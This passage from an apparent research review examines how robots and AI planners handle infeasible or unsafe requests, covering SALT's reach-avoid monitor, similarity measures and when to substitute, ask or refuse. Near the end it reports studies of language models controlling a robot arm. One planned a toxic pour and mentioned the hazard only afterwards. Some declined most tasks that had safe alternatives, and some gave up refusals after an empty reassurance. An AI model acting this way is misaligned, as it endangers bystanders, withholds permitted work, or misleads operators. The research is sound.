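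Most of the benefit came from the threshold, which set a separate minimum for safety. Many more robots fell without it, even though the version in the third row still included F in the energy. One likely reason is that C is a product over 16 components. Raising the probability for each component from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the energy by 0.87, which outweighs a fall in F from 0.99 to 0.50. Removing the threshold probably also disabled the quick switch to another policy.

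Adjusting the goals lowered the tracking error by only about 1.5% and took most of the computing time. The more robust policy on its own survived slightly more often than EPO (97.7% against 96.8% across the walking tests) but followed commands less precisely. EPO's advantage is therefore a better balance between precision and survival.

### Keeping the goal out of the policy

The methods so far give the policy or controller a target, but the policy in *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) never receives one. It is a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. Without guidance, it may carry out any of the behaviours it has learned, such as opening a drawer or pressing a switch.

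A separate dynamics model predicts how the scene will look after a given sequence of actions. The user supplies several images of the desired outcome. If φ(gᵢ) is the encoding of image i and ẑ the predicted encoding of the scene, the program computes

d = log Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(gᵢ) − ẑ‖² / σ )

where σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A higher d means that the prediction is closer to at least some of the images. At each denoising step, the program calculates how the actions would have to change to raise d and shifts them in that direction. The user can also supply images of outcomes to avoid.

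Du and Song compared DynaGuide with an ordinary goal-conditioned policy at a simulated desk. When the goal images closely matched the scene, the goal-conditioned policy succeeded almost every time, while DynaGuide averaged 70%. They then used goal images that showed the drawer or switch in the desired position but the robot and all the other objects in random positions. The goal-conditioned policy's average success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide's was 5.4 times as high, or at most about 54%.

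Some of these images probably showed scenes that the robot could not fully reproduce. The same problem occurred in a test with movable cubes, where an image might show the blue cube on the left while the real cube was on the right. The goal-conditioned policy again did much worse than DynaGuide. Du and Song attribute this to the goal-conditioned network receiving an unfamiliar combination of scene and goal, whereas each part of DynaGuide receives only familiar inputs. In DynaGuide, the mismatch affects the distance calculation, where errors from several images partly cancel. DynaGuide also used all the images at once, while the goal-conditioned policy received one per attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the goal out of the policy.

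A simpler variant draws several action sequences from the unguided policy and executes the one with the highest d. It also beat the goal-conditioned policy on the poorly matched images, but with the cubes it did no better than the unguided policy. Like Doctor, it can choose only among the proposed actions. Guidance during denoising can produce rarer behaviour, but too much guidance makes the movements jerky or incoherent.

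Neither variant detects that a goal is impossible. If no action leads to the desired scene, the program still favours the actions whose predicted outcome looks most like it. The robot may then carry out a practised task that the user didn't ask for, as the GR00T checkpoints did.

### How substitutes go wrong

Projection works well only if the estimate of the feasible set is accurate. Suppose the vehicle's program assumes a limit of 2 m/s², but today's load tips at 1.5 m/s². The command (1.73, 1.15) then tips the load over, even though the program projected correctly. If the assumed limit is too low instead, the vehicle is needlessly slow. Ye and colleagues warn that their learned estimates may be unreliable for goals that were rare in training.

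Even with a perfect estimate of the feasible set, the nearest feasible point can be a bad choice if the set is not convex. Suppose a waypoint lies inside a wall, 5 cm from the far side and 15 cm from the near side. The nearest free point is in the next room, and the route there may be 20 m long. A program can avoid this by choosing the point closest to the waypoint among those the robot can reach by a short path. Pulling the waypoint back towards the robot until it is out of the wall also works if the space between the robot and the wall is free.

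A small change in the command can also cause a large change in the substitute. Suppose the vehicle carries a less stable load that lowers its limit to 1 m/s², and the program divides each component by its maximum before measuring distance. The command (3, 2) then has two equally near substitutes, a fast turn at about (2.37, 0.42) with a radius of 5.6 m and a slow turn at about (0.63, 1.58) with a radius of 0.4 m. If a slight tremor of the operator's hand moves the command from (3, 1.98) to (2.97, 2), the vehicle switches from the fast turn to the slow one. Paredes and Hereid's filter could face a similar choice, because its limit on the robot's energy can split the allowed foot positions into two intervals.

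To prevent such jumps, the program can add a penalty for departing from the previous substitute:

g' = argmin [ d(g, g*) + ρ·‖g − g_previous‖² ]

A larger ρ gives steadier behaviour but a slower response when the operator does change their mind. Lee notes that frequent changes of target can make drones oscillate, and penalises control effort to smooth their motion. EPO switches to another usable policy only after that policy has built up a sufficient advantage over the current one. Without this rule, it switched 31 times per episode instead of about twice, and the tracking error hardly changed.

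Projection also tends to put the substitute exactly on the edge of the feasible set, with no room for error. At (1.73, 1.15), an extra 0.1 m/s raises the sideways acceleration to 2.1 m/s², above the limit of 2. Scaling the command to 1.6 m/s² leaves a margin and makes the vehicle only 11% slower, at about (1.55, 1.03). The lander's boundary and the walking robot's rule for shrinking margins serve the same purpose.

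A margin on the current command does not ensure that a feasible command will exist a moment later. Suppose the vehicle is 2 m from a wall and can brake at 2 m/s². Driving towards the wall at 3 m/s breaks no limit yet, but stopping from that speed takes 2.25 m. Richter and colleagues point out that their map also guarantees feasibility only for the current state. To extend the guarantee, they require every plan to end in a set of states where the controller can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely. In the wall example, this means accepting a speed only if the vehicle can still stop before the wall.

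## Choosing an alternative the user would accept

The designer of a projection chooses its measure of distance, but the user may use a different one. Suppose someone asks a robot arm for a red bowl, but the arm would drop it. If they want to eat soup, a brown bowl will do, but if they are sorting the kitchen by colour, they would prefer a red mug. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SALT, a system that predicts whether a robot's policy can carry out a request safely. If it can't, SALT looks for a similar goal that the policy can reach, proposes it and waits for the user's answer.

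### The reach-avoid value

SALT's feasibility estimator is a network that approximates the reach-avoid value, V(s; g). The designer first supplies two functions of the state. The target function l(s) is zero or negative when the robot has reached goal g and positive otherwise. The failure function h(s) is positive in a failure state, such as a collision, and zero or negative otherwise. If the policy takes the robot from s = s₀ through the states s₁, s₂ and so on, then

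V(s; g) = min over τ of max{ l(s_τ), max over κ ≤ τ of h(s_κ) }

The inner maximum is the highest value that h has taken up to time τ, so a collision still counts after the robot has backed away from the wall. The outer maximum takes the larger of that value and l at time τ, which is zero or negative only if the robot is at its goal and has not failed on the way. The minimum over τ then picks the time when this result is lowest. V ≤ 0 therefore means that the policy reaches the goal without failing first. A failure after arrival doesn't count, so V is still zero or negative if the robot touches its goal and then hits a wall.

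A network can learn V from single steps, because the value satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to that of the next state s′:

V(s; g) = max{ h(s), min{ l(s), V(s′; g) } }

The minimum covers both ways to succeed, being at the goal now and reaching it later. The maximum lets a current failure override both.

Suppose a vehicle needs three steps to get within 0.5 m of its goal. The function l is the squared distance to the goal minus 0.5², as in one of SALT's test tasks. The failure function h is the negative of the distance to the nearest wall.

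| Step | Distance to goal | l | Distance to wall | h | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 3.75 | 1 m | −1 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 1 m | 0.75 | 0.3 m | −0.3 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.2 m | −0.21 | 0.5 m | −0.5 | −0.21 |

The run ends at step 3, where V is the larger of l and h, which is −0.21. At step 2, the minimum of 0.75 and −0.21 is −0.21, which is larger than −0.3, so V is again −0.21. The same calculation gives −0.21 at step 1. If the vehicle had cut 0.1 m into the wall at step 2, h would be 0.1 at that step, and V would be 0.1 at steps 1 and 2.

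Jeong and colleagues train the network with a discounted version of the equation, which suits standard reinforcement-learning algorithms:

V(s; g) = γ·max{ h(s), min{ l(s), V(s′; g) } } + (1 − γ)·max{ l(s), h(s) }

The added term is the value the state would have if the run ended there. It makes the estimate more cautious, because a robot that stopped early would not have reached its goal. At step 1 of the successful run, V is 0.27 with γ = 0.9, which wrongly predicts failure, but −0.21 again with γ = 0.9999. During training, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.9999.

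The network treats the goal as a part of the state that never changes, so one network covers every goal. The policy stays fixed while the network learns from simulated runs. V therefore describes what this policy will do, and a developer who retrains the policy also has to retrain the network.

### Searching near the requested goal

If V(s; g*) is positive for the user's goal g*, SALT solves the projection problem with V as the test of feasibility:

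g′ = argmin d( E(g), E(g*) ) over all g with V(s; g) ≤ 0

The encoder E turns a goal into a list of numbers, such as an object's position or a summary of its description, and d measures how far apart two such lists are. Both can depend on what the user intends to do with the result.

When the goals are a few objects on a table, the program checks each one. For continuous goals, it draws 100 samples from a normal distribution centred on the request, with variance 0.1, keeps those with V ≤ 0, and proposes the one closest to the request. If none passes, it doubles the variance and draws 100 more. If wider searches also find nothing, the robot asks the user for a new goal. Jeong and colleagues rarely had to widen the search.

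In the navigation task, a simulated vehicle drives at constant speed through a narrow passage to a point on a line at the far end. The user picks the point's coordinate, from −3 to 3. The policy learned by imitating 50 demonstrations for each of three goals, at −3, 0 and 3. In one example, the user asks for 2. Clipping would leave this goal unchanged because it is well within the permitted range, but the policy drives the vehicle into a wall. The vehicle could presumably have reached the point, since the demonstrations include goals on both sides of it. SALT predicts the collision and proposes a different point on the line.

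SALT's proposals, like other projected commands, usually lie just inside the edge of the approved set, where a small error in V reverses the prediction. Widening the search adds to the risk, because each new sample is another chance to approve a bad goal. If no goal is feasible, a network that wrongly approves 1% of goals has about a 63% chance of approving at least one of 100 samples, assuming independent errors.

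### How often the predictions are right

Jeong and colleagues checked the navigation network on a grid of a million combinations of state and goal. The network approved 56.79% of them. The vehicle then failed in 1.28% of all combinations, so about 2% of the approved goals were unsafe or out of reach.

In the harder manipulation task, a simulated Franka Panda arm has to lift a red mug, a brown bowl or a red bowl, and it fails if the gripper closes without the object. The policy imitated 100 human demonstrations per object. Jeong and colleagues drew 1,000 test cases near the decision boundary, where V is close to zero, and repeated the test with ten random seeds. The network approved 72.62% of these cases, and 12.64% of all cases were approved but failed. About 17% of approved goals therefore failed, so passing the filter does not guarantee that a goal is safe.

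Without the filter, 27% of attempts in this sample would have failed, so it removed only part of the risk of failure. Of the goals it rejected, 47% were ones the robot could have achieved, and for each of these the user would receive an unnecessary counter-proposal. These error rates do not apply to cases further from the boundary, which should be easier.

They also compared SALT with two other monitors. The ensemble trains five copies of the policy and stops the robot when the copies disagree too much about the next action. RewardSum, like SALT, predicts how the whole run will turn out, but estimates an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. The table converts their results into the shares of failing and successful runs that each monitor flagged.

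| Monitor | Navigation: failures flagged | Navigation: successes flagged | Manipulation: failures flagged | Manipulation: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | 90% | 2% | 52% | 18% |
| Ensemble | 9% | 16% | 84% | 49% |
| RewardSum | 14% | 8% | 18% | 12% |

In navigation, SALT was clearly the best. The ensemble may have missed so many collisions because policies that imitate the same demonstrations can agree on an action that leads into a wall. RewardSum may have missed them because good rewards elsewhere in a run can offset a failure when rewards are summed, whereas the maximum in the reach-avoid value preserves it. The comparison with the ensemble is inexact because 22% of its navigation runs failed, compared with 42% for the other two monitors.

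The manipulation results are less convincing. SALT's predictions were correct in 74.4% of cases, but 74.4% of the runs succeeded, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been equally accurate. Its F₁-score, the combined score that Jeong and colleagues report, would have been higher than SALT's, at 0.85 against 0.83. SALT is still useful if a failed grasp is worse than a needless alarm, since it lowered the failure rate among approved runs from 26% to 17%. If failures are very serious, the ensemble might be the better choice, even though it stopped half of the successful runs.

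### Measuring which goals are similar

The monitor determines which alternatives are possible, and the similarity measure determines which one the robot proposes. Jeong and colleagues consider four measures:

- **Euclidean distance** compares the positions of the objects, so the best substitute for a mug is whatever stands next to it.
- **Text embedding** uses BERT, a language network, to turn the description of each object and the user's intention into a list of numbers. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
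- **A language model**, GPT-4o, receives the intention and the requested object and picks the most closely related item.
- **A personalised measure**, SIRL, learns from the user's own choices. The user sees three objects at a time and picks the two that are most alike. Training moves those two closer together in the network's internal representation and pushes the third away.

The first test of the personalised measure, the text embedding and the language model used ten kitchen objects and three intentions: sorting by colour, microwaving soup and serving wine at a formal dinner. For each intention, five objects served as requests, and each measure's choice was compared with a simulated user's. The personalised measure picked the simulated user's favourite in 12 of the 15 cases, and the other two each did so in 9.

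The two language-based measures sometimes chose alternatives that didn't fit the user's purpose. When the user was sorting by colour and asked for a red mug, both chose a white one. They did worse as the intentions became more complicated, while the personalised measure continued to do well. But the test favoured the personalised measure, which learned from the same simulated user who judged the answers and received 20 hand-made features for each object, covering colour, material and function. A real person's choices would be less consistent, and a robot would have to work out those features from its camera.

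When a measure didn't rank the favourite first, it usually still ranked it in the top three. A robot could therefore offer three alternatives instead of one, if it can reach them all. The user would have more to read, but the robot would not need such a precise model of their preferences.

### Which alternatives people accepted

To find out what people accept, Jeong and colleagues showed 20 annotators from two university laboratories a table with the mug and the two bowls. For each object and each of two intentions (drinking soup and sorting by colour), the annotators marked which other objects would be acceptable instead. Jeong and colleagues then ran SALT from 1,000 random starting states per object and compared its proposals with these answers.

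With the personalised measure or the language model, SALT matched the annotators in 70% to 100% of cases. This range overstates how good the proposals were, because a case also counts as a match if SALT judges the original request to be safe and keeps it. For example, the robot could always lift the brown bowl, so requests for it never needed a substitute. Jeong and colleagues therefore also report the cases in which SALT had to propose something else. The personalised measure and the language model again did best, and Euclidean distance did badly in most of them.

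The text embedding chose poor substitutes when the user asked for the red bowl. Its proposals matched the annotators' answers in 2.13% of cases when the bowl was for soup and 10% when it was for sorting by colour. There were only two possible substitutes, so a random choice would probably have done better. The embedding presumably favoured the mug for soup and the brown bowl for sorting, although the brown bowl is better for soup and the mug is better for sorting.

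Sometimes the user would accept none of the feasible alternatives. When the request was the red mug and the purpose was drinking soup, 35% of the annotators wanted neither bowl. A robot that always substitutes the nearest feasible object would disappoint at least those annotators, however well it measures similarity.

These results come from annotators who judged the alternatives without waiting for a robot, turning down a proposal or watching a grasp fail. All the tests took place in simulation, and SALT received exact information about the scene that a real robot would have to estimate. It also received the user's purpose, although people who ask for a mug seldom say why they want it.

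### Whether to act, report, ask or refuse

SALT always asks before it substitutes a goal, but a designer can also let the robot act without asking or make it refuse. Suppose the user would accept the substitute with probability q, carrying out an unwanted substitute costs W, and asking costs A, including the delay and any danger while the robot waits. Acting without asking costs (1 − q)·W on average, so the robot should ask when

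A < (1 − q)·W

For the red mug, q was at most 0.65, so asking is worthwhile once an unwanted substitute is about three times as bad as a question. If 98% of users would accept the substitute, an unwanted one has to be 50 times as bad as a question for asking to be worthwhile. The choice also depends on whether the user can notice the substitution in time to correct it.

| Response | Time available | Cost of a wrong substitute | When the user can notice |
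|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute silently | Too little for an answer | Lower than the cost of waiting | From the robot's behaviour, if at all |
| Substitute and report | Too little for an answer, but enough to correct the result | Low, because the user can undo it | As soon as the report arrives |
| Propose and wait | Enough, and the robot can wait safely | High, or the user's preference is unclear | Before the robot acts |
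| Refuse and explain | Enough to reach or stay in a safe state | High, and no good alternative is known | Before the robot acts |

Silent substitution is most justified when the robot is about to fall or crash. In *Loco-Loco-RL*, Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a walking policy for a small humanoid robot that scans the ground ahead with a cheap depth sensor. On rough ground, the robot often slowed down or stepped away from places that might make it fall, and near a ledge it sometimes ignored the commanded speed. Asking the operator first would probably have taken too long in these situations.

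This caution protects the robot but also limits how rough a terrain it can cross, as Dowdy and colleagues acknowledge. An operator might not notice that the robot is overriding a command, because it moved less than commanded even on flat ground. Slow walking near a ledge then looks like ordinary imprecision, and the operator may push the joystick further. A light or sound signalling the override would prevent this without delaying the robot.

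It is also reasonable for the system to change something without telling the user if the user never specified it. For example, Paredes and Hereid's walking filter moves the robot's next footstep, but the user only asked for a walking speed, and a message about every step would be a nuisance.

Small corrections don't necessarily make people feel they have lost control. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two safety filters on 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One filter stepped in early and changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as possible. The other did nothing until the last moment and then took over completely. The early filter intervened more often (30.3% of the time, against 19.7%), but its average correction was smaller (0.184, against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the early filter felt significantly more in control than those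 with the abrupt one, and not significantly less than drivers with no filter. They also left the track less often than drivers with no filter.

The simulator displayed visual cues when a filter intervened, so the study does not test silent substitution. The filters also helped the drivers stay on the track, which they already wanted to do. A driver would probably object to even a smooth correction if it took the car to a different destination.

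The same approach can replace refusals by software agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* trains a fallback policy for agents that act through text. In a driving task, for example, the system takes a recovery action instead of refusing.

#### Reporting the substitution

Reporting a substitution afterwards lets the user correct it only if the result can still be undone. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six general-purpose AI models as controllers of a simulated robot arm in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash predicted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but planned to pour first and mention the gas in its final report, which would be too late to protect anyone nearby. The command was dangerous rather than infeasible, but a report after an irreversible substitution also comes too late for the user to correct it.

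A report must also match what the robot did. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a planner that passes short instructions to a robot's policy. The planner is given the rule that its reply to the user and its instruction to the robot must describe the same act. A second model then uses the camera image to identify the object that has arrived at the destination, and reports a failure if it is not the requested one. This check could catch unplanned substitutions, such as the policy moving a bowl when the user asked for something else.

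*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes a similar check for robots that follow a generated picture of the desired scene. A model checks whether the picture shows a different object from the one requested, such as corn in the pan instead of a sweet potato. This can catch the error before the robot moves, when it is easy to correct.

#### Proposing an alternative and waiting

Proposing an alternative leaves the decision to the user, and people seem to trust robots that do this. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) showed 54 people short written scenes in which someone gave a robot an unsafe command, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. Each participant saw one of three responses to each scene and rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when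 it refused and offered something safer, such as fetching a dolly.

The gap between obeying and refusing is large, but the gap between the two refusals is only 0.09. The study didn't include a plain refusal, so it can't show how much trust the alternative itself added. The participants were mostly 18 to 24 years old and based in Ukraine, and they read about robots instead of working with them. They also knew that every command was risky, whereas the user of a real robot may think the robot is mistaken.

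*NarraGuide* (2025) tested a real guide robot with 20 participants, who each accepted an average of 2.9 suggestions and rejected 0.9. However, these suggestions did not replace infeasible requests. People lose little by accepting another exhibit on a tour, so they may be pickier about a substitute for something they asked for.

A robot that asks about every small change wastes the user's time. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) proposes a way to decide when the user's input matters most. The system helps a person steer a robot arm towards one of several objects, and continually computes which way the arm should move to reach each one. The robot takes more control when these directions agree and gives the person more when they diverge, for example because an obstacle can be passed on either side. The paper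 cites earlier studies in which some users preferred to keep control even though the task took longer, and in which users fought against assistance that went the wrong way. It tests its own system only with simulated users.

Applied to substitutes, this rule would let a robot start moving while it waits for the user's answer. If the brown bowl and the red mug are on the same shelf, the robot can drive to the shelf before it knows which one the user prefers. It only has to stop and wait when the choice would change its path.

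#### Refusing without a substitute

CarryOn's planner must not replace a named object, even if the object is missing or another one would be easier to grasp. Wang and colleagues argue that no later step can undo an action on the wrong object, while a report that the object is missing comes quickly and can be corrected. If the robot has no skill that does what the user wants, the planner must send no instruction and name what is missing.

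The planner has more freedom when the request is vague. If a vegetarian says "serve me food", the planner may choose a carrot. If the user's profile rules something out, the planner should look for a permitted alternative before refusing. A named object is a stronger sign of a preference than a general wish, though the annotators who accepted a bowl in place of a mug show that it isn't always decisive.

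*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its planner derives a "safe goal" that may differ from the request, and uses a safe alternative if the scene contains one. This completes more of what the user wanted when the unsafe part of the request was incidental. For example, a robot asked to put a hot pan on a plastic tray could use a free metal rack instead. But this approach also gives the planner more chances to misjudge which part was incidental.

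Alt's results show that a robot can refuse too readily. Ten of the eleven tasks had a second version of the scene that offered a safe way to do the job, such as putting a knife on a clear strip of worktop instead of in a child's toy box. The table shows what the models did when they controlled the simulated arm.

| Model | Unsafe action | Safe alternative | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |
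| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| All six | 25% | 29% | 46% |

When the models only had to describe or plan a response in a single turn, they chose the safe alternative in 55% of cases, so part of the problem is controlling the robot. Failed movements may explain some of the drop, since they preceded 37% of the unfinished tasks in harmless scenes. The alternatives still reduced the rate of unsafe actions on the same ten tasks from 40% to 25%.

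However, encouraging a model to offer alternatives can weaken its refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a language model's internal activity when it receives harmful requests. Steering the model only towards refusal leaked the smallest amount of harmful content but rarely produced a useful alternative, while steering it only towards alternatives leaked the largest amount. Combining the two gave the best balance. The experiment concerns text, but a robot that searches hard for a substitute could similarly do part of something it should have refused.

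A user may also reject the refusal and the alternative and repeat the command. In Alt's closed-loop tests, models that had declined a hazardous command complied in 22% of cases when the operator insisted, mostly after a reassurance that contained no new information. Alt suggests that an override should require the operator to acknowledge the specific hazard. Similarly, overriding a judgment that a command is infeasible would require the operator to give a fact that could change that judgment, such as that someone has moved the obstacle.
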